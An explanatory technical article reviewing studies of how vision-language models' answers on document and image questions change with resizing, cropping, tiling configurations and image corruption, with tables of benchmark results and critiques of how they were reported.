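The excess averages 5.59 points and is largest on documents. Nine of the 28 intervals include zero, six of them for the two InternVL models, which answered only 22 to 95 questions per benchmark while the others answered 256 or 512. InternVL3-8B's excess of 16.67 points on DocVQA is five questions out of 30. Even the two InternVL3.5 results whose intervals exclude zero are weak evidence, because each reflects a net difference of four questions, and four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

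Without the InternVL models, the mean excess falls to 4.92 points overall and 6.25 on DocVQA, but 27 of the 28 values are still positive and the other is zero.

The excess includes flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so it measures instability rather than lost accuracy. It also applies only to images at a boundary where the token grid gains a row or column. In Qwen3-VL these boundaries come about every 32 pixels, so a random one-pixel resize would cross one roughly once in 32 tries. Cropping an inch of margin from a page at 150 DPI removes 150 pixels and almost always crosses several.

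### One image in two configurations

The images in a crossing pair differ in both pixels and configuration, and either difference could change the answer. Lin and colleagues therefore processed both images in both configurations, which they call "low" and "high" after the number of tokens or tiles. They could then test the effect of the pixels by comparing the two images in the same configuration, and the effect of the processing by comparing one image in both configurations.

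In this test, changing the configuration caused more flips than changing the image, by 3.56 to 7.93 points, in all four models: Qwen3-VL-8B, MiniCPM-V-4.5, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL3-8B. The way the model processes the image therefore contributes to the instability.

The test does not show which part of the processing causes the flips, because switching from two tiles to four moves the seams, enlarges the letters and adds tokens all at once. Judging by the published token counts, the high configuration uses about 2.6 times as many tokens as the low one for InternVL3, 2.2 times for MiniCPM and 1.6 times for LLaVA-NeXT. For Qwen3-VL it uses only about 7% more, which barely changes the size of the letters. Lost detail therefore probably doesn't explain most of Qwen's flips, though it may explain some of the other models' flips.

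Using the same configuration for both images reduced disagreement between the answers by 3.3 to 9.0 points. With the high configuration, accuracy rose by 3.0 points for MiniCPM, 2.0 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.7 for InternVL3, and stayed the same for Qwen3-VL. With the low configuration, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.7 points.

### Reading the text behind a wrong answer

Lin and colleagues then collected 300 wrong answers that the model corrected when it processed the same image in the other configuration. For each one, they kept the visual tokens that had produced the error and changed only the prompt. In this test, called guided reading, the prompt asked the model to read text from the image. Where needed, it also described the field or gave its location, but it never contained the answer. A reading counted as successful only if it reproduced the complete answer, including signs and units.

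The models succeeded in 178 of the 300 cases (59.3%), so in those cases the information was available to the language model when it gave the wrong answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Unused* that in most current VLMs, the image comes before the question and tokens can draw only on what precedes them. The question therefore cannot affect how the model represents the image, and answering and reading differ in what the model extracts from that representation. Models that transcribed maths problems correctly but answered them without showing their working had a similar gap between reading and answering.

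However, guided reading is easier than answering because the prompt names the field and its location, and finding the right text in a crowded image can be the hardest step. The result shows that the letters were legible, but when answering, the model may have failed to find the text rather than found it and failed to use it. In the other 122 cases, the models could not transcribe the whole answer even with help, so unreadable detail may explain many of those errors.

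The 59.3% is a share of only the VLM errors that another configuration can fix, so it excludes questions that a model gets wrong however it processes the image.

### Blocking attention to the answer

Attention knockout tests whether a model relies on a particular part of an image. It sets the attention weights between the text tokens and that part to zero, so the text tokens cannot use it. If the output changes, the model was probably relying on that part.

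In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) showed that image information can reach the answer indirectly. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe photos and blocked the answer tokens from attending to the image. The model still named many of the objects, because the question tokens had already encoded a summary of the image. When they instead blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, the model named none of the objects from its original description.

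Lin and colleagues therefore blocked the question and answer tokens from attending to the image region that contained the correct answer, in every layer of the language model. Blocking any tokens can disrupt a model, so they repeated the test with an equal number of visual tokens from elsewhere in the image and subtracted that effect. The table shows the results for LLaVA-NeXT.

| Net effect of blocking the region with the answer (%) | Answering: answer changed | Guided reading: transcription lost |
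|---|---|---|
| Configuration that gave the right answer | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Configuration that gave the wrong answer | 38.5 | 74.4 |

When the model answered the question, it relied on the region far less in the configuration that led to the error. Its reliance was about equal in both configurations when it read the text under guidance. All four percentages match whole numbers out of 39, so the test probably covered about 39 questions.

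The researchers also measured how much the block lowered the probability of the text the model had originally produced. For the key words, the difference between the right and the wrong configuration was 1.6 natural-log units larger when answering than when reading (95% interval 0.84 to 2.41), or a factor of about five in the probability of each token.

These results fit the idea that the configuration weakens the model's use of legible text, but they do not show why. A model that answers "1" instead of "24" probably took its answer from somewhere else, so blocking the "24" would be less likely to change it. We would therefore expect a model to rely little on the right region when it answers wrongly, whether it overlooked the text or saw it and chose something else.

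Knockout can also miss some of the model's reliance on a region. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) warns that if researchers block attention in one layer, information may already have passed between tokens in earlier layers. Blocking every layer prevents this for the text tokens. But the vision encoder has mixed neighbouring patches before that point, so tokens just outside the blocked region may carry some information about the answer.

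All the knockout evidence on configuration changes comes from LLaVA-NeXT, which Lin and colleagues chose because they could map its visual tokens to regions of the image. LLaVA's January 2024 announcement of the model gives 672 by 672 pixels as its largest square input. If a whole Letter page were shrunk to that height, 10-point capitals would be about 6 pixels high. Current models receive documents in much more detail.

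*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies knockout to two newer models, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, but does not use it to compare visual configurations. In Qwen3-VL-4B, cutting off the question's tokens from the image lowered accuracy on one set of questions about relations between objects from 99.5% to 59.0%. Cutting off only the last token before the answer had no effect. The way the question's tokens gather information from the image would therefore be a natural place to look for the failure in newer models.

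Veikherman and colleagues provide evidence from inside a second model, but about objects rather than text. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B, from the LLaVA-NeXT generation, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photos. For visual tokens inside the object's outline, they checked whether the language model's output layer ranked the right word, such as "yellow", above the alternatives. A small classifier combined the rankings from all layers, and a separate test checked whether the model had located the object.

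LLaVA had encoded the necessary information in an estimated 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen in 70.0%. Lower bounds that allow for mistakes by the classifier are 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found the information and 12% of the rest. The difference supports the diagnosis that the models encoded information without using it, but about three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. A trained classifier may be able to extract information that the model can't easily use.

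### How many answers guidance recovers

Lin and colleagues also tested whether guidance could restore the original answers. In the opening example, they gave MiniCPM its own reading of the image along with the original question, and it changed its answer from "1" to "24". They tried four groups of methods on the 178 errors with readable answers and counted an error as recovered if any method corrected it.

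| Guidance added | Newly recovered | Total recovered | Share of 178 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to check its answer | 33 | 33 | 18.5 |
| Point to the relevant field or location | 32 | 65 | 36.5 |
| Have the model read or describe the image first, then answer | 82 | 147 | 82.6 |
| Select the most useful of the model's own readings, then answer | 26 | 173 | 97.2 |

The 97.2% combines the results of many attempts, and no single method achieved it. It also leaves out the 122 errors whose answers the models could not transcribe. Across all 300 errors, the recovery rate is 57.7%.

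Much of the guidance relies on information that a developer would not have. The second group of methods uses annotations that mark the relevant text. The fourth uses the correct field values to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, or annotations to pick out relevant excerpts. Asking the model to check its answer needs neither annotations nor correct values, and recovered 33 of the 300 errors (11%). Lin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable automatic recovery remains unsolved.

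The recovery test uses only known errors, so it doesn't measure how often the same guidance would make a right answer wrong. This matters because a developer wouldn't know which answers are wrong and would have to apply the guidance to every question. Having the model read the text before answering looks the most promising, since it added 82 recoveries, but some versions of that method also told the model which field mattered.

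### Enlarging the words a model attends to

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, found a similar gap between locating text and using it. They rendered text passages as images and asked four open models questions about them. In the second half of each model's layers, attention to the passages containing the evidence rose well above attention to the rest of the page, even when the model's answer was wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, had already reported the same pattern in several model families answering ordinary questions about images.

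To test whether emphasis would help, Zeng and colleagues enlarged only the known evidence, to 1.5 times its size. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different passages. The change corrected 219 wrong answers and made 55 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%. The 219 corrected answers make up 32% of the original errors. The paper's text gives this share as 21.9%, but its table shows that 21.9% is their share of all the questions.

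A real system does not know where the evidence is, so their method, attention-guided adaptive rendering (AGAR), takes the location from the model's own attention:

1. It renders the text and records the position of every word.
2. It runs the model once and finds the patches that receive the most attention in the second half of the layers. It selects eight patches on a single page, or about 2% of the patches in a longer document.
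3. It renders the text again with the words in those patches enlarged to 1.5 times their size, then asks the question again.

The F1 scores in the table measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The random version enlarges words in randomly chosen patches.

| F1 score | Natural Questions: plain | Random | AGAR | HotpotQA: plain | Random | AGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
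| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.8 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 46.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 67.4 | 31.5 | 31.6 | 32.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 54.8 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| Glyph | 59.3 | 63.0 | 67.8 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 59.6 |

AGAR improved every score in the table, by 1.3 to 8.5 points. Zeng and colleagues report relative gains, which look larger. For example, their 18.1% improvement for Qwen on HotpotQA is a rise from 39.7 to 46.9, or 7.2 points. Enlarging random words usually did little, so it matters which words are enlarged. Highlighting the attended regions, the remedy in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 0.8 points with extra brightness and 1.9 with extra contrast.

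Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models find the evidence but fail to use it. Their tests support this less directly than guided reading does, because attention to a word does not prove that the model can read it. They rendered the text at 9 pixels, so capitals were only about 6 pixels high, close to the size at which reading begins to fail. Enlargement raises them to about 9 pixels, so part of the gain may come from the text being easier to read. AGAR also helped more when the text was harder to read, adding 17.6 points on blurred HotpotQA pages and 6.8 on clean ones. Asking the models to transcribe the evidence before and after enlargement would show how much of the gain comes from better reading.

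AGAR adds few visual tokens, about 9% on single pages, but it runs the model twice. It also needs the model's attention weights, which rules out closed services such as Claude, Gemini and GPT. Because it renders the page again from the original text, it does not work directly on scans or photos.

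## Document questions asked of full pages and of crops

Cropping can enlarge the remaining text, for example by removing a page's margins. It can also remove distracting content, or a heading that the answer depends on. In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) separated several of these effects. They gave the open model Qwen3.6-35B the pages that contain the answer to a question, then showed it the same evidence in other layouts.

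Their questions came from two collections. For *SciEGQA*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,623 questions about scientific papers and marked the page regions that each answer depends on. The second, ViDoRe-v3, supplied 1,488 questions about English documents such as industrial reports. Every image-only version had about 16,000 visual tokens per question, regardless of the number of images. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each answer with a reference answer, and only fully correct answers counted.

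### The same evidence in different layouts

| Input | SciEGQA (%) | ViDoRe-v3 (%) | What differs from the full page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page | 79.98 | 55.24 | |
| Whiteout | 82.01 | 56.05 | Everything outside the evidence is white |
| Crops as separate images | 81.45 | 51.55 | No surroundings, larger text, new geometry |
| Crops packed onto one canvas per page | 81.15 | 55.65 | As above, but with fewer images |
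| Full page and crops | 83.73 | 52.62 | A quarter of the tokens go to the page, the rest to crops |
| Full page and the text of the crops | 82.87 | 56.12 | Some of the page's tokens go to extracted text |
| Text of the crops only | 53.97 | 53.16 | No image |

Legibility explains little of the results in this table, at least for SciEGQA, where most questions need only one page. If a Letter page rendered at 300 DPI fills 16,000 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, the model receives it at 1.4 times its original width and height, with 10-point capitals about 41 pixels high. That is several times the height at which models start to misread text.

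Whiteout keeps the evidence at the same size and position and leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so any gain comes from removing the surrounding content. It added 2.0 points on SciEGQA (95% interval 0.5 to 3.5) and 0.8 on ViDoRe-v3, where the interval includes zero. The gains were largest, at 4.5 and 1.8 points, when the evidence covered less than a tenth of the page, and they disappeared when it covered 30% or more. Jo and colleagues caution that the questions grouped by evidence size also differ in other ways.

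Painting the rest of the page white also directs the model to the evidence, which can clarify what a question means. One SciEGQA question asks how many economic concepts a passage lists. The passage it was written about lists four, but the abstract on the same page names three. The model answered three when given the full page and four when everything but the passage was painted white. Both answers were plausible from the full page, so this error is weak evidence of how well the model reads.

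Crops contain the same evidence as the whiteout version. The two scored about the same on SciEGQA, but crops scored 4.5 points lower on ViDoRe-v3. Missing headings or captions cannot explain that difference, because whiteout removes them too. Packing the crops onto one canvas recovered 4.1 of the 4.5 points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.9), although the canvas also enlarges the text and changes its position. The lower score on ViDoRe-v3 therefore seems to come mainly from splitting the evidence into separate images.

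However, a canvas does not preserve everything. One ViDoRe-v3 page lists items for "Product Tracing" and "Verification" in neighbouring columns. When the model received crops or a canvas, it placed some of the tracing items under verification, although all the text was still there. It answered correctly when it also received the full page.

### A fixed allowance shared between page and crops

Adding crops to the full page gave the best result on SciEGQA and one of the worst on ViDoRe-v3. The fixed token allowance helps explain the difference, because it leaves the page only 4,000 tokens when crops are added. Jo and colleagues also tested the page alone at that size to separate the effect of shrinking it from the effect of adding crops.

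| Change in accuracy (points) | SciEGQA | ViDoRe-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Page reduced from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens | −2.2 | −3.7 |
| Crops added with the other 12,000 tokens | +6.0 | +1.1 |
| Net change | +3.8 | −2.6 |

The crops helped on both benchmarks, but on ViDoRe-v3 they did not make up for the smaller page. The split may also favour SciEGQA, because the researchers tried five splits on that benchmark's questions and this one did best.

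Claude, Gemini and GPT limit the tokens for each image separately, so adding a crop usually leaves the page at its original resolution. Developers who use them pay for more tokens but avoid the loss in the first row. For these developers, the second row is the better guide, although it comes from one model, tested on pages smaller than some of these services accept.

The trade-off also applies when extracted text replaces image tokens. Jo and colleagues built a system that finds four relevant pages, chooses up to five regions on each and sends the text from those regions along with the page images. It does not need the benchmark's evidence boxes. With a high token limit, it scored 78.1% on SciEGQA, compared with 75.5% when all the tokens went to the page images. With the lowest limit, including the text reduced the average number of tokens for the page images from about 3,800 to 1,500, and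 accuracy fell from 69.2% to 65.9%.

### Larger text without more detail

Much of the benefit of enlarging text by cropping may not depend on finer detail. To test this, Jo and colleagues shrank the pages for each question to fit in 1,000 tokens, then enlarged the blurred images to fill 16,000.

| Accuracy (%) | SciEGQA | ViDoRe-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 65.74 | 42.47 |
| Reduced to 1,000 tokens, then enlarged to 16,000 | 78.31 | 51.21 |
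| 16,000 tokens from the original page | 79.98 | 55.24 |

The enlarged pages recovered 88% of the gain on SciEGQA and 68% on ViDoRe-v3. At 1,000 tokens, 10-point capitals on a single Letter page are about 10 pixels high, which is legible but only a third of the height of a token. Spreading each letter over more patches evidently makes it easier for this model to use. Extra tokens alone help much less. Filling the allowance with blank images instead raised accuracy on SciEGQA by only 3.3 points.

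These results differ from those of Schild and de Melo, who found that when they enlarged charts, diagrams and general pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B got many questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Dense pages of small print may benefit more from enlargement than pictures do, but the studies also used different models.

Cutting a page into quarters lowered accuracy considerably, even though the text stayed about the same size. With 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 69.4% on SciEGQA and from 55.2% to 47.8% on ViDoRe-v3. In the tests of commercial services, tiles improved answers about large photos, but those tiles overlapped and the models also received an overview. Here the models received the quarters without the full page, and a fixed grid can cut through a table or a line of text. The 10.5-point loss on SciEGQA is over five times the gain from whiteout, so where a crop's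 edges fall may matter more than how much clutter it removes.

### Complete regions and tight crops

Yu and colleagues compared whole papers, evidence pages and evidence regions as inputs, using the same prompt. All 12 general-purpose models did better with the region than with the page, by an average of 5.6 points.

| Accuracy on SciEGQA (%) | Whole paper | Evidence page | Evidence region | Region minus page |
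|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.43 | 81.39 | 85.15 | 3.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.02 | 79.98 | 81.21 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.99 | 68.45 | 74.31 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.95 | 69.69 | 77.02 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.30 | 60.51 | 65.87 | 5.4 |
| InternVL3-38B | 10.23 | 48.18 | 64.14 | 16.0 |

Unlike Jo and colleagues, they did not hold the number of tokens constant, so part of the gain from page to region may come from larger text. The pages were rendered at 300 DPI. Under the older size limits, which apply to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model would receive capital letters more than twice as tall from a region 6.5 inches wide and 2 inches high as from a full Letter page. A similar effect may explain part of the large gain for InternVL3, which cuts images into fixed-size tiles.

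The regions were also designed to avoid the usual problems with cropping. Annotators drew them before anyone wrote a question, and had to include a figure's caption and a table's title and notes. The experts wrote questions that a reader could answer from the regions alone. The benchmark therefore shows what a correct and complete crop can achieve, and a developer can expect less from a rough box around a number.

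In a smaller test of how much completeness matters, Yu and colleagues gave 300 of the questions to Qwen3.5-27B with the evidence in several forms, including blocks that layout software had cut from the page.

| Images given to Qwen3.5-27B | Correct out of 300 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence pages | 254 | 84.67 |
| Regions drawn by people | 271 | 90.33 |
| Software-cut blocks that overlap the evidence | 258 | 86.00 |
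| All software-cut blocks from the pages | 214 | 71.33 |

Complete regions yielded 17 more correct answers than the full page, but blocks from roughly the same places yielded only four more. Jo and colleagues also selected from regions cut by layout software, using a similar rule, and their crops scored only 1.5 points higher than the full page on SciEGQA. In both cases, the software may have separated a table or figure from its caption.

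Sending every block had the same drawback as cutting the page into quarters, because the model received most or all of the page's content in pieces. It got 40 fewer questions right than with the intact page. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed evidence from several pages, from 85% to 57%. Some of these failures may have occurred because there were too many blocks for the model's input limit, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such failures affect the comparison.

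### Keeping the page alongside the crop

In *HierDoc*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested crops on long documents without telling the system where the evidence was. One trained model selects an average of about two pages per question, and another selects about three regions on those pages. Qwen3-VL-8B then answers from the pages, the crops and the text extracted from the crops. The table shows results for 1,082 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of long PDFs. The values marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes the researchers report.

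| Input to the answering model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Selected pages | 50.8 |
| Pages and random crops | About 52.2 |
| Pages and selected crops | About 53.6 |
| Pages, selected crops and their text | 53.6 |
| Selected crops and their text, without pages | About 48.0 |

Gu and colleagues report a 5.51% gain from adding crops and text to the pages, and a 5.51% loss from removing the pages. Both are relative changes. The gain is 2.8 percentage points over the 50.8% accuracy of pages alone. They don't state the base for the loss, but only the page-only score fits their rounded results for both accuracy and F1. Accuracy without pages was therefore about 2.8 points below pages alone and 5.6 points below the full combination.

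Adding random crops from the same pages raised accuracy by about 1.4 points, roughly half of the 2.8-point gain from well-chosen crops. Some random crops probably contained the evidence by chance, and a second, larger view of part of a page may itself help. The differences are small, since 2.8 points is 30 questions, and every result except the one for random crops comes from a single run.

Carvalho, Dias and Martins (2025), in *CropVLM*, found the same ordering with a different method. They trained a small network to propose one crop for each question, rewarding crops that made the correct answer more likely when an answering model was given both the crop and the full image. The table shows the scores of SmolVLM, a very small open model, with images of up to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

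| SmolVLM's score | Full image | Crop only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 60.13 | 54.72 | 62.14 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 26.84 | 29.70 | 30.72 |
| TextVQA (text in photos) | 55.02 | 53.37 | 56.88 |
| ST-VQA (text in photos) | 58.66 | 56.62 | 60.81 |
| Average | 50.16 | 48.60 | 52.64 |

The crop alone was worse than the full image on everything except infographics. Infographics are often very tall and full of small print, so enlarging the text may help more than losing context hurts. The test is somewhat unfair to crops used alone, because the network learned to choose crops that complement the full image. A network trained to choose crops that replace the full image would probably choose larger ones.

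### Gains that shrink at high resolution

How much a crop helps depends on what the model could already read. Carvalho and colleagues paired their network with Qwen2.5-VL-3B at two input sizes and averaged the results over the four benchmarks above and three sets of questions about small details in photos.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score | 448 px: alone | With crop | 1,792 px: alone | With crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
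| DocVQA | 69.52 | 84.41 | 92.50 | 92.83 |
| InfographicVQA | 44.03 | 55.95 | 75.55 | 75.60 |
| HR-Bench 4K (photos) | 51.88 | 65.13 | 67.75 | 66.38 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 56.42 | 67.14 | 74.11 | 74.46 |

The crop raised the average by 10.7 points at 448 pixels but by only 0.35 at 1,792 pixels, where accuracy on HR-Bench 4K fell slightly. A Letter page in 10-point type is hardly legible at 448 pixels, so a crop can make its text readable. At 1,792 pixels, the capitals are about 16 pixels high and most of the text is legible without a crop.

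The full image at 1,792 pixels also scored higher on DocVQA than the page and crop together at 448. Cropping is therefore mainly a way to save tokens when a model can accept a larger image. At 448 pixels, the two have an eighth as many pixels in total as the large image, though choosing the crop takes extra work. When the page already exceeds the service's limit or the print is very small, a developer can't get the same result by sending a larger page.

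### When the crop misses the evidence

All of these gains depend on finding the right region. Yu and colleagues had models mark the evidence on the correct page, then cropped the marked regions and gave only those crops to Qwen3.5-27B to answer the question.

| Input to Qwen3.5-27B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| True evidence regions | 77.02 |
| Full evidence page | 69.69 |
| Regions chosen by GLM-4.6V-Flash after training on the task | 52.80 |
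| Regions chosen by Qwen3.5-27B itself | 51.26 |
| Regions chosen by GPT-5.2 | 41.22 |
| Regions chosen by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.29 |

A correct crop raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.3 points. When Qwen chose its own crop, its accuracy fell 18.4 points below its full-page score. A model may be able to answer a question from a page but not draw an accurate box around the evidence. The low score for Claude's regions doesn't measure how well Claude answers questions, since Claude only supplied the coordinates.

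Yu and colleagues scored the boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The best average was only 39%. Across the models they compared, IoU and final-answer accuracy had a correlation of 0.98.

Carvalho and colleagues found no such relation. On 4,370 questions about text in photos, boxes from an early version of their network matched human-drawn boxes better than those from the final version, with an IoU of 17.9% against 14.5%. Yet SmolVLM answered 52.2% of the questions correctly with the early version and 57.0% with the final one. The final version's boxes were larger, covering 29% of the image on average instead of 13%, and they contained the whole human box in 64% of cases instead of 23%.

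The two results are compatible. The human boxes on the photos fit tightly around the relevant text, so a generous crop gets a low IoU even if it contains everything needed. Yu and colleagues' regions already include titles and notes, and their test removed the rest of the page, so any evidence outside the crop was lost. In both studies, covering the evidence matters more than fitting it tightly. When Carvalho and colleagues modestly enlarged the human boxes, accuracy could rise further, but shrinking the boxes reduced it immediately.

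A wrong crop can hurt performance even when the model also sees the full image. Carvalho and colleagues trained another network to copy tight boxes, but its boxes covered about 1% of the image and almost never contained the whole region that people had marked. Adding these crops lowered SmolVLM's average score from 50.2 to 47.9, apparently because the close-ups were irrelevant.

### Cropping without training

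*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) proposed ViCrop, a method that needs no training. It chooses a crop using the answering model's attention or gradients, which measure how strongly parts of the image affect the output. The model then answers from both the full image and the crop. Carvalho and colleagues compared ViCrop with their trained network on the same seven benchmarks.

| Average score | Alone | With ViCrop (better version) | With CropVLM |
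|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 336 px | 36.69 | 41.35 | 42.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 448 px | 56.42 | 59.75 | 67.14 |

ViCrop, a training-free cropping method, helped both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. With LLaVA-1.5, it came close to CropVLM, a trained network. With Qwen2.5-VL, CropVLM was well ahead on documents, raising the DocVQA score from 69.5 to 84.4, compared with at most 72.3 for ViCrop.

CropVLM had a resolution advantage in this comparison, because its network chose crops from an image of up to 2,048 pixels, while ViCrop had to locate the evidence in the same small image that the answering model received. If the text is unreadable at that size, attention may be a poor guide to where to crop. Resolution does not explain the whole difference, because CropVLM still raised Qwen's DocVQA score to 77.9 with a 512-pixel input. Its network had also trained on questions from DocVQA, which probably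 helped.

Like AGAR, ViCrop does not work with closed services, but CropVLM does because it only changes the images they receive. With GPT-4.1 nano, CropVLM raised the average score from 41.3 to 47.4, again at a low input size of 512 pixels.

### Tables that lose their headings or units

A user of dots.ocr, an open model that converts document pages into structured text, reported a case in which cropping made matters worse. The model parsed a table well on the full page and badly as a tight crop. This is a single report, and it allows at least three explanations:

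- The crop may have reached the model at a different scale, with letters larger or smaller than it handles best.
- The full page may have provided context, such as a title that helps the model interpret the columns.
- A table that fills the whole image may be unfamiliar to a model that mostly learned from complete pages.

The controlled studies make each of these causes plausible but can't show which applied. Painting the rest of the page white would remove the context while keeping the table's size and position. If the model still parsed the table well, lost context would be an unlikely cause.

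Lost context can also change the correct answer without any reading error. In an invented example, a Letter page has a table of revenue by region. The words "in thousands of dollars" appear under the title in 5-point type, and the South's row contains the figure 1,385 in 10-point type. The question is how much revenue the South brought in.

The next table shows what an older Claude model would receive from the page at 300 DPI. The table on the page is 6.5 inches wide and 2 inches high, or 2.5 inches high with its title and unit line.

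| Image sent | Cap height of 10-point text | Cap height of the unit line | Answer the image supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page | 10.9 px | 5.4 px | $1,385,000, if the unit line is legible |
| Table without title or unit line | 23.5 px | Cropped off | 1,385, unit unknown |
| Table with title and unit line | 23.5 px | 11.7 px | $1,385,000 |

A model that reads every digit in the tight crop correctly may still answer $1,385, which is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Nothing in the crop indicates that the line giving the unit is missing, so a high confidence score would not rule out this error. The full page includes the unit, but in print so small that the model may miss it and make the same mistake.

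The wider crop avoids both problems without making the letters smaller. The service shrinks both crops because of their width, so an extra half inch of height doesn't change the scale. A crop that extended to a note at the foot of the page would be so much taller that the service would have to shrink it further. Sending the note as a second crop, with the full page to show how the two relate, would keep both legible.

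Whether the missing line matters depends on the question. The model could use any of the three images to correctly answer which region had the highest revenue, or what share of the total came from the South, because the same unit applies to every row.

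## Testing robustness to framing and resolution

Benchmarks usually score a model on one version of each image, so they don't measure how easily its answers change when the image is altered. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Llama-3.2-11B answered 49.9% of questions correctly on the original images, and Qwen3-VL-2B answered 46.6%. When Schild and de Melo padded or enlarged the images, an average of 17.3% of Llama's answers turned from right to wrong and 8.3% from wrong to right, which puts its accuracy at 40.9%. For Qwen, the averages were 9.0% and 8.5%, so its accuracy barely changed, at 46.1%. A developer who chose by the original score would have picked Llama, which did worse on the altered images, though some of those images had extreme shapes.

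Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) splits each drop in accuracy into harmful flips, from right to wrong, and helpful flips, from wrong to right. In its mildest tests on one benchmark, 1.8% of answers flipped harmfully and 1.1% helpfully. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, although 2.8% of the answers had changed between right and wrong.

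### Broad tests of image corruption

Saxena and colleagues altered images in 49 ways. They applied 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as mirroring, at a single strength, for a total of 133 settings. Nine open models answered 869 questions from MMBench, a benchmark of general pictures, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level exam questions with images. The models had to reply with a single letter. The table shows how much accuracy two model families lost on MMBench.

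| Loss of accuracy on MMBench (points) | Qwen3-VL: mild | Strong | InternVL3.5: mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upsample" (enlargement by 1.5 or 6 times) | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion, which bends the image | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise, like the grain of a dark photo | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
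| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile" and that a mild spatial change can lower scores more than a severe-looking change in colour or noise. Mild glass blur lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while strong JPEG compression lowered most of them by less than one. But most of the evidence for this conclusion comes from glass blur. Mild elastic distortion lowered scores less than strong noise did, and the loss was one point or less in 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a mild alteration.

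The "mild" label may also be misleading. Glass blur did more damage at its mildest setting than at its strongest. The published settings differ only in how much they smooth the image, and the extra smoothing at the strongest setting may hide the scrambled pixels.

"Upsample" caused the largest loss for every model on MMBench, up to 33.9 points. Gemma 3 lost 32.1 points, which is hard to explain if "Upsample" only enlarged the image, because Gemma normally resizes every image to one fixed square and would have received almost the same picture. The program may have enlarged the image and then cropped it to its original size. At six times the original scale, that would leave a thirty-sixth of the picture. The loss would then come from missing content and would be weak evidence about the effect of resampling.

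A plain border, the alteration most like a page margin, did little harm when narrow. On MMBench, a 10-pixel border was never among the five mild alterations that most reduced a model's score, so it lowered no model's score by more than 2.8 points. The JPEG result is less useful for documents because most MMBench questions do not depend on small print.

A benchmark's questions can make a model look robust to image corruption if the model hardly uses the images to answer them. Saxena and colleagues define visual gain as a model's accuracy with the images minus its accuracy without them. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro images, and its accuracy rose by about half a point on average when they were corrupted. Qwen3-VL-8B started from 35.2% on MMMU-Pro and lost at most 9.0 points. Its "Thinking" version, which reasons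 at length, started from 50.0% and lost up to 23.1 points.

### Reasoning over damaged text

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 systems on 812 questions that require both reading and reasoning. Sixteen of the systems are VLMs. In the other two, a text-recognition model transcribes the image and a language model answers from the transcript. Of the questions, 482 are about documents, receipts, signs, handwriting and similar text, and 330 are about charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

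The researchers damaged each image with glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, a colour shift or artificial snow, at three strengths each. They summarise the 15 results in two measures. If A₀ is accuracy on clean images and A_c is accuracy under condition c, then

average retention = the mean of min(A_c / A₀, 1) over all conditions,

worst-case retention = the lowest A_c / A₀.

The cap of 1 stops gains under one condition from cancelling losses under another. The table covers the charts, tables and diagrams, and its last column shows clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

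| Charts, tables and diagrams (%) | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 | 98.0 | 86.0 | 61.5 |
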